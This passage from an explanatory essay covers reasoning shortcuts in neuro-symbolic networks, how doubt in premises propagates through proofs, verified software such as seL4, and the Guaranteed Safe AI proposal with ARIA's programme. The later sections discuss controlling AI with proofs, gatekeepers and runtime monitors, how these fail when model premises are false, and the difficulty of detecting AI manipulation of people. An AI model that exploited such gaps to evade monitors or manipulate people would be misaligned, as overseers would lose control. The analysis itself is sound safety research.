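Reading images separately is not enough if the training data leave out some combinations. In another test, the networks were trained on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits: 0 + 6, 2 + 8, 4 + 6, 4 + 8, 1 + 5, 3 + 7, 1 + 9 and 3 + 9, in either order. A network can get every training sum of even digits right by reading 0 as 1, 2 as 3, 4 as 5, 6 as 5 and 8 as 7. For example, 4 + 8 becomes 5 + 7, which is still 12.

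There are six consistent ways to read the even digits, because 4 can be read as anything from 4 to 9 and the sums then determine the rest. The same holds for the odd digits, starting from 9, so there are 36 readings in all and 35 are wrong. (The paper's appendix says 49, but the equations allow only 36.)

If people label the images of 4 and 9, only the correct reading should remain. Marconato and colleagues tested this with and without an extra term in the training objective that rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often. The table gives F1 scores, which combine missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 100. The first number is for the sums and the second for the digits.

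| Training | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums only | 85.1 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 0.2 | 98.1 / 0.3 |
| Sums and labels for 4 and 9 | 84.9 / 0.1 | 99.3 / 21.5 | 98.1 / 0.2 |
| Sums, labels and the extra term | 91.9 / 88.0 | 99.4 / 41.5 | 98.2 / 98.6 |

From the first number in each pair alone, Logic Tensor Networks would appear to have solved the problem in every row. The second row also shows that training may not find the correct interpretation even when the shortcuts have been removed in theory.

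The driving test used real dashcam scenes, with 21 yes-or-no concepts and four possible actions. DeepProbLog scored 71.4 on actions and 39.4 on concepts. When it was also trained on concept labels, its concept score rose to 60.5 and its action score fell to 68.2. A concept score of about 60 may be near the limit for this network and these labels, because a network trained only on the concept labels scored 60.3 and many of the left-turn labels were wrong. So shortcuts probably explain about 21 points of the shortfall in the concept score, and the rest comes from poor labels and the difficulty of the images.

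### What the remedies cost

Concept labels are the most direct remedy. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues' later overview, *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025), points out that in the worst case people would have to label every combination of concepts. With 21 concepts there are about 2 million combinations, but the driving data set has only 16,000 training images.

Another version needs only a handful of labelled examples of each concept. It uses them as prototypes and trains the network to recognise a concept by its similarity to them. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Andolfi and Giunchiglia, 2025) reports that this significantly improves the learned concepts, both on the even and odd digits and on driving scenes. The method depends on the network representing examples of the same concept similarly. According to the 2025 overview, neither prototypes nor full concept labels have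 removed every shortcut from the driving task.

Training a network on several tasks that share the same concepts can rule out wrong readings of those concepts. Marconato and colleagues trained networks on three pairs of digits, (0, 1), (0, 2) and (1, 3). In addition, a network can read 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4 and still get every sum right. In multiplication, it can read 2 as any digit, because 2 appears only in a product with 0. Only the correct reading gets both the sums and the products right. Across all three methods, the concept scores were 0 for addition alone, between 38 and 78 for multiplication alone, and at least 98 for the two together.

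This needs no concept labels, but someone has to find a second task that separates the concepts and collect answers for it. Asking which digit is larger is not always enough. If the training pairs are 4 + 5 = 9 and 3 + 2 = 5, a network could read 4 as 3, 5 as 6, 3 as 4 and 2 as 1, and still get the sum and the comparison right for each pair.

For an unfamiliar task, it helps to know in advance whether the rules allow shortcuts. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, 2026) describes a program that determines this and then adds constraints until only the intended reading remains. The paper also proves that the question is coNP-complete, so in the worst case answering it probably takes an enormous amount of computing. One wrong reading that satisfies the rules proves that shortcuts exist, but showing that there are none may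 require ruling out a vast number of readings. Adding constraints isn't always possible. For example, nobody can change the rules of addition to make digits easier to learn.

A network can also represent uncertainty about its symbols. Suppose the XOR data can't show whether the network reads 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s. Given a 1 followed by a 0, a network that reflected this uncertainty would assign a probability of one half each to (1, 0) and (0, 1). DeepProbLog's usual network cannot do this because it estimates each digit independently. If it gives each image a 50% chance of being a 1, it also gives 25% each to (1, 1) and (0, 0), so the label is wrong half the time.

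A method called bears trains 5 to 10 networks and encourages them to interpret the concepts differently while still fitting the labels. Their averaged answer is uncertain only where they disagree, which in the driving example would be about pedestrians and red lights but not green lights. A newer method, NeSyDM, uses a single diffusion model that fills in the concepts step by step, so each can depend on the others. It matched or improved on bears in estimating its uncertainty and in recognising concepts in unfamiliar situations.

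Both methods show which concepts not to trust and which to label first, but neither removes a shortcut by itself. In the experiments with BEARS, using it to choose what to label fixed shortcuts with fewer labels than the usual ways of choosing.

### When the rule is learned too

So far the rule has been fixed and correct. Optimists about theory induction want programs to find the rules as well, which allows many more shortcuts. Suppose a network reads a pair of digits together and must also learn the rule that connects its reading to the label. It could put the answer to XOR in the first position and a 0 in the second, and learn the rule "the label is the first digit". Its labels would always be right, but it would misread some of the pairs and the rule would be wrong. A person who read the rule would learn nothing about XOR, because the network would have computed XOR before applying the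 rule.

According to the 2025 overview, such joint shortcuts can far outnumber the ordinary ones. Even concept labels don't always prevent them, because a network can learn the right concepts and still combine them with the wrong rule.

### Large models

A large pretrained model has been trained on many uses of the word "pedestrian", so one could prompt it for the concepts and pass its answers to a program. Stein and colleagues (2025), in *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, compared this approach, using Google's Gemini, with networks trained through a rule in a system called Scallop. In the great majority of problems that the Scallop networks got right and Gemini got wrong, the Scallop networks had also made mistakes about the input, but those mistakes happened to lead to the right answer. In a scene of coloured blocks, for instance,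 both approaches got the size of some objects wrong, but the program ignored the object that the Scallop network had got wrong.

This shows that most of the trained networks' apparent advantage was not real, but not how often Gemini's own concepts were right. Marconato and colleagues expect pretraining to work like concept labels and shared tasks combined, since a model has to tell colours and shapes apart to match millions of images with their captions. They also cite recent tests in which large vision models failed to recognise some basic visual concepts. Whether large models learn reasoning shortcuts in the strict sense is still an open question, and answering it would require extending the existing theory.

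Asking a model several times and taking a vote is not a reliable check, because voting reduces independent slips but not errors that the model makes consistently, as Li and colleagues prove. If a model misreads the same 5% of contracts in the same way every time, a thousand votes will still leave about 5% of the answers wrong. By contrast, the networks in bears are useful because their training encourages them to disagree.

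### Why the provers avoid the problem

AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof don't have to learn what their symbols mean, because the symbols pass directly from the network to the engine. Even if AlphaGeometry's language model did not distinguish midpoints from the feet of altitudes, the engine would still construct a midpoint whenever the model output the symbol for one. Similarly, a tactic in AlphaProof does whatever Lean defines it to do.

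AlphaGeometry calculates even its diagrams from the symbols in the written problem. If it had to read problems from photographs and were rewarded in training only for finished proofs, it could learn a shortcut. A network that reported AB = AC for every triangle would make many theorems much easier to prove, and the deduction engine could not detect that the equality was not in the picture.

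## What a proof is worth when its premises are uncertain

A misread diagram, a mistranslated rule and a law that only happens to fit the data so far all give a deduction engine false premises. How far we can trust the engine's conclusion depends on how many premises it uses and whether their errors tend to occur together.

### How doubt adds up

If a conclusion follows from k premises, each false with probability ε, the chance that at least one premise is false is at most kε, the sum of the separate chances. The conclusion is therefore true with probability at least 1 − kε, whether or not the errors are independent. If they are independent, all the premises are true with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ.

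| Premises | Chance that each is true | Chance that all are true, if errors are independent | Minimum, however errors are related |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 90.4% | 90% |
| 100 | 99% | 36.6% | 0% |
| 100 | 99.9% | 90.5% | 90% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.0% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 99.99% | 90.5% | 90% |

The conclusion itself may be more probable than this, because it can be true even if one of its premises is false.

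Only distinct premises count, not the number of steps or how often the proof uses each premise.

A lottery with 100 tickets and one winner shows how the 0% in the second row can occur. For each ticket, the statement "this ticket will lose" is 99% probable, but one ticket must win, so the 100 statements can't all be true. If 100 premises instead depend on the same thermometer reading, so that they are either all true or all false, the chance that all of them are true is 99%. So if we know only that each premise is 99% probable, the chance that all of them are true could be anything from 0% to 99%.

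### Premises that contradict each other

A program that accepted every statement with a probability of at least 99% would accept, for each of the 100 lottery tickets, that the ticket will lose. If the program also accepted that one ticket must win, its premises would contradict each other, and in ordinary logic every statement follows from contradictory premises.

Suppose a hospital program has learned from past records that every patient with a certain infection receives drug X, and that no patient over 80 does. The rules don't conflict until Rosa, who is 84, arrives with the infection. The program then deduces both that Rosa receives drug X and that she does not. From the first conclusion it can deduce "Rosa receives drug X or Rosa has a broken leg", since an "or" statement is true if either part is. The second conclusion rules out drug X, so the program concludes that her leg is broken.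 It could prove in the same way that her leg is not broken.

Large sets of learned rules are likely to contain such conflicts. Among 1,000 rules there are almost 500,000 pairs, so if one pair in 100,000 conflicts, we should expect about five contradictions. Others may appear only when three or more rules combine. Quan and colleagues' test, in which a prover tries to derive "False" from the premises, finds only the contradictions the prover can reach in the time allowed. Cyc's designers divided its statements into separate contexts and required consistency only within each one. AlphaGeometry's geometric rules can't produce a contradiction of this kind because they contain no "not". A false premise in AlphaGeometry can lead to more false facts, but it doesn't make every statement provable.

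### Logics that allow for doubt

Ordinary logic never withdraws a conclusion when it gains a premise. In a non-monotonic logic, a new fact can remove an old conclusion, so rules can have exceptions. We could rewrite the hospital's rules like this:

- A patient with the infection receives drug X, unless the program can derive that the hospital withholds it.
- The hospital withholds drug X from a patient over 80, unless the program can derive that the patient receives it.

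If the only fact the program has about Rosa is that she has the infection, it concludes that she receives the drug. Adding her age produces two consistent sets of conclusions, one in which she receives the drug and one in which the hospital withholds it. Neither set includes a conclusion about her leg. If doctors decide that the age rule takes priority, they can delete its "unless" clause, and the program then no longer concludes that she receives the drug.

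Reasoning with "unless" clauses takes more computing than reasoning with rules like AlphaGeometry's, which a program can apply until no new facts appear. The program has to guess which exceptions apply, then check that the conclusions are consistent with those guesses. There can be 2ⁿ combinations for n such clauses, and no known method avoids exponential growth in the worst case, although solvers handle many large practical problems. Stored conclusions also become less useful, because the program may have to recheck them whenever a relevant fact arrives.

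Probabilistic logics such as DeepProbLog give each premise a probability and add up the probabilities of all the combinations of true and false premises from which a conclusion follows.

Suppose a diagnosis follows if a scan and at least one of two blood tests are reliable. Each of the three is reliable with probability 90%, independently. There are two proofs, one for each blood test, and each has an 81% chance of having only true premises. The chance that at least one does is 0.9 × (1 − 0.1²), or 89.1%. Treating the proofs as independent would give 96%, which is too high because both depend on the scan, so the chance can't exceed 90%.

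To calculate the probability of a conclusion correctly, the program must keep track of which premises its proofs share. With 100 uncertain premises, there are about 10³⁰ combinations of true and false premises. Programs can often group these into a much smaller calculation, but not always. A faster method is to draw 10,000 combinations at random and count how many lead to the conclusion, which usually gives an answer within one percentage point. That is accurate enough for a diagnosis but not for showing that a machine fails less than once in a million uses, because 10,000 draws would almost certainly include no failures.

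### When people write the premises

Software is the easiest place to prove something useful about the world, because people can write down exactly what a program should do. Many theorems about the operating-system kernel seL4 have the form {P} C {Q}, which means that if condition P holds before the code C runs, then Q holds afterwards. One of them is about swapping two capabilities, which are tokens that give a program access to part of the system. It states that if the kernel contains no references to objects that no longer exist before the swap, it will contain none afterwards.

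The kernel has about 10,000 lines of C code, its simplest specification has about 3,000, and its proofs have more than 100,000. He and colleagues put the human effort at about 20 person-years, while *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts it at 27.

Language models can now do a good part of this work. The system built by He and colleagues proved 77.6% of the seL4 theorems, while Isabelle's main automatic prover proved 40.3% on its own. He and colleagues' system also proved 67.6% of the theorems about starting up the kernel, a part of the project left out of its training data. It proved only about 20% of the 393 theorems whose human proofs were longer than ten lines, so the theorems it proved account for 36% of the lines in the human proofs. The researchers also had the system finish human proofs from their opening lines,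 and estimated that this would save experts 71% of the effort on average.

As proofs become cheaper, more of the remaining doubt concerns the 3,000 lines of specification and the assumptions around them. ARIA lists three ways a verified program can still fail:

- The specification may be incomplete.
- The threat model, which describes the attacks to defend against, may omit a real one.
- The proof may depend on something unverified, such as a compiler or a processor, that doesn't behave as assumed.

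The calculation that assumes independent errors is too optimistic for security, because an attacker searches for a false premise and needs only one. A proof with 100 premises gives the attacker 100 chances to find one.

Verified software has a good but imperfect record so far. In a programme run by the American defence research agency DARPA, verified components such as seL4 withstood sustained attacks on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. But in 2017 Pedro Fonseca and colleagues found 16 bugs in three verified distributed systems, which run across several computers. All of the bugs came from false assumptions that the verified code relied on.

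### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes using proofs to control AI systems that act on the physical world. The approach has three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A *safety specification* states a property the system should have, such as a limit on the probability of some harm. A *verifier* produces a quantitative guarantee, ideally a proof, that the system meets the specification according to the world model. The model can be incomplete, but it must cover every effect relevant to the specification and, where feasible, err on the side of caution.

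In 2023, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro proposed computer chips that run a program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys certain rules. They proposed similar requirements for drones and DNA synthesis machines. They argue that even a superintelligent AI can't do what is provably impossible.

Andrew Dickson objects that such proofs would only be about a model, and nobody can prove the model matches the world. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reply by Nora Ammann, quotes his example of the Perseverance rover. Engineers verified the software for its landing on Mars, but the proof didn't cover the landing itself or the possibility of a defective transistor. Dickson adds that a proof about a physical system also requires detailed data about its starting state, which is often unavailable. In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says modelling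 biology in this way would need "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether it turns out to be 20 or 49. She wants models that are sound over-approximations, which allow for everything that can happen and probably for more.

Suppose a self-driving car is travelling at 20 metres per second. Its designers don't know how good the road surface will be, so they assume only that the brakes take effect within half a second and then slow the car by at least 5 metres per second every second. The car travels at most 10 metres before the brakes take effect and at most 40 metres afterwards. The designers can therefore prove that it will stop within 50 metres on any road where these assumptions hold.

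On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 1 metre per second every second, and stopping would take 210 metres. The proof would still be valid, but its premise would be false. The designers could extend the model to cover ice, but the car would then need 210 metres of clear road at all times, which would make it useless in a town. A model that allows for more possibilities is more likely to be true, but it restricts what the system can do.

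The dispute is mainly about how often a model can be both sound and useful. One commenter on Ammann's post called the claim that useful over-approximations are feasible "risible". Another commenter asked how anyone would produce an over-approximation of human psychology to prove that an AI won't manipulate people. That case is hard because a model that allowed for every possible human reaction would probably rule out the AI saying anything at all.

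Ammann also proposes a runtime monitor, a program that compares incoming measurements with the model's predictions and switches to a more cautious backup system when they disagree. The monitor is useful even with a guarantee, contrary to what the first commenter thinks, because the guarantee depends on the model being right and the monitor can detect when it is wrong. A more serious problem is that the monitor may detect the error too late. It can slow a car down when it notices the wheels slipping, but that doesn't help if the first sign of ice comes during an emergency stop.

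Dickson also says that advocates expect proofs to guarantee a zero failure rate. Agustín Martínez Suñé, who now works on ARIA's programme, replies that the approach doesn't rely on such a guarantee, since the specification can involve probabilities.

Suppose a proof establishes that the chance of harm is at most one in a million if the model is right, and there is a 1% chance that the model is wrong in some important way. The overall chance of harm could then be as high as about 1%, or 10,000 times the figure in the proof. A tighter proof would make almost no difference. A monitor that caught nine out of ten model errors in time to prevent harm would reduce the limit to about 0.1%. Dickson is right that nobody can prove the model correct, but the proposal can work without that if we have good evidence about how often the model is wrong.

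Such evidence is harder to get when a program has learned the model from data. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) argues for learned models that can be formally analysed, and cites work on models whose error researchers can measure. But average error can be misleading. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, concludes that accurate predictions alone don't show that a model is safe, because errors can lead to unsafe decisions and persist when the model updates. A program that plans with the model also tends to pick actions for which the predictions are too favourable, because it searches for actions with good predicted results.

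### Safeguarded AI in 2026

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme began in 2024 as an attempt to put Dalrymple's proposal into practice. It aimed to show that AI could work under mathematical guarantees in important industries. Its founders hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper", a system that checks the AI's outputs first.

ARIA has since changed much of this plan. In November 2025 it cancelled the programme's funding for specialised AI models. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than he expected, and that many of the abilities he needed would probably arrive without special funding. ARIA moved the £18 million to open-source tools for building models and checking proofs. Dalrymple later became an adviser, and Ammann replaced him as director.

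In the revised plan of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann writes that international agreement on a gatekeeper is now less likely to come in time. The programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* web page, the agency dropped a planned second round of funding for physical applications and is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects. Their targets range from software that contains AI agents to code on millions of Android devices. The programme will end in late 2027.

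ARIA attributes these changes to the speed of AI progress, which disproved its assumption that dangerous models might not become openly available. The changes are not evidence that modelling the physical world failed. Still, funding has moved towards software, where critics and advocates largely agree that proofs are useful. Hatfield-Dodds is "broadly a fan" of using AI to write verified software, but he doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

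### Counting false premises

The cybersecurity projects could partly show how often verified systems fail because a premise was false. In each eight-week cycle, a team spends six weeks building a system and proving that it meets a stated specification under a stated threat model. An independent group with full access to the team's work then spends a week trying to break the system, and everyone reviews the results in the last week.

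For each successful attack, ARIA could publish whether the cause was a bug in the proof checker, a gap in the specification, an attack outside the threat model, or a false assumption about something unverified. It would also help if the same group attacked unverified systems that do the same job. If verified systems break just as often, the proofs add little security. If they break much less often and the remaining failures come from a few kinds of premise, engineers will know which premises to check more carefully.

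Eight projects that each completed eight cycles by the end of November 2027 would give only 64 attacks. If the first 60 all failed, we could be about 95% confident that fewer than one such attack in 20 would succeed, assuming the attacks were independent. That would be encouraging for a firewall, but it would fall far short of showing a one-in-a-million failure rate. Attackers will also have more than a week, and their AI tools will keep improving.

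For cars, power grids and other physical systems, engineers could record each measurement that fell outside the model's range, whether the monitor detected it in time, and whether harm followed. Near misses are more common than accidents, so engineers would learn fairly quickly whether the models were sound. Manipulation by AI is much harder to study this way, because nobody has a model of human reactions precise enough for us to tell when a prediction has failed, and people may not notice they have been manipulated.
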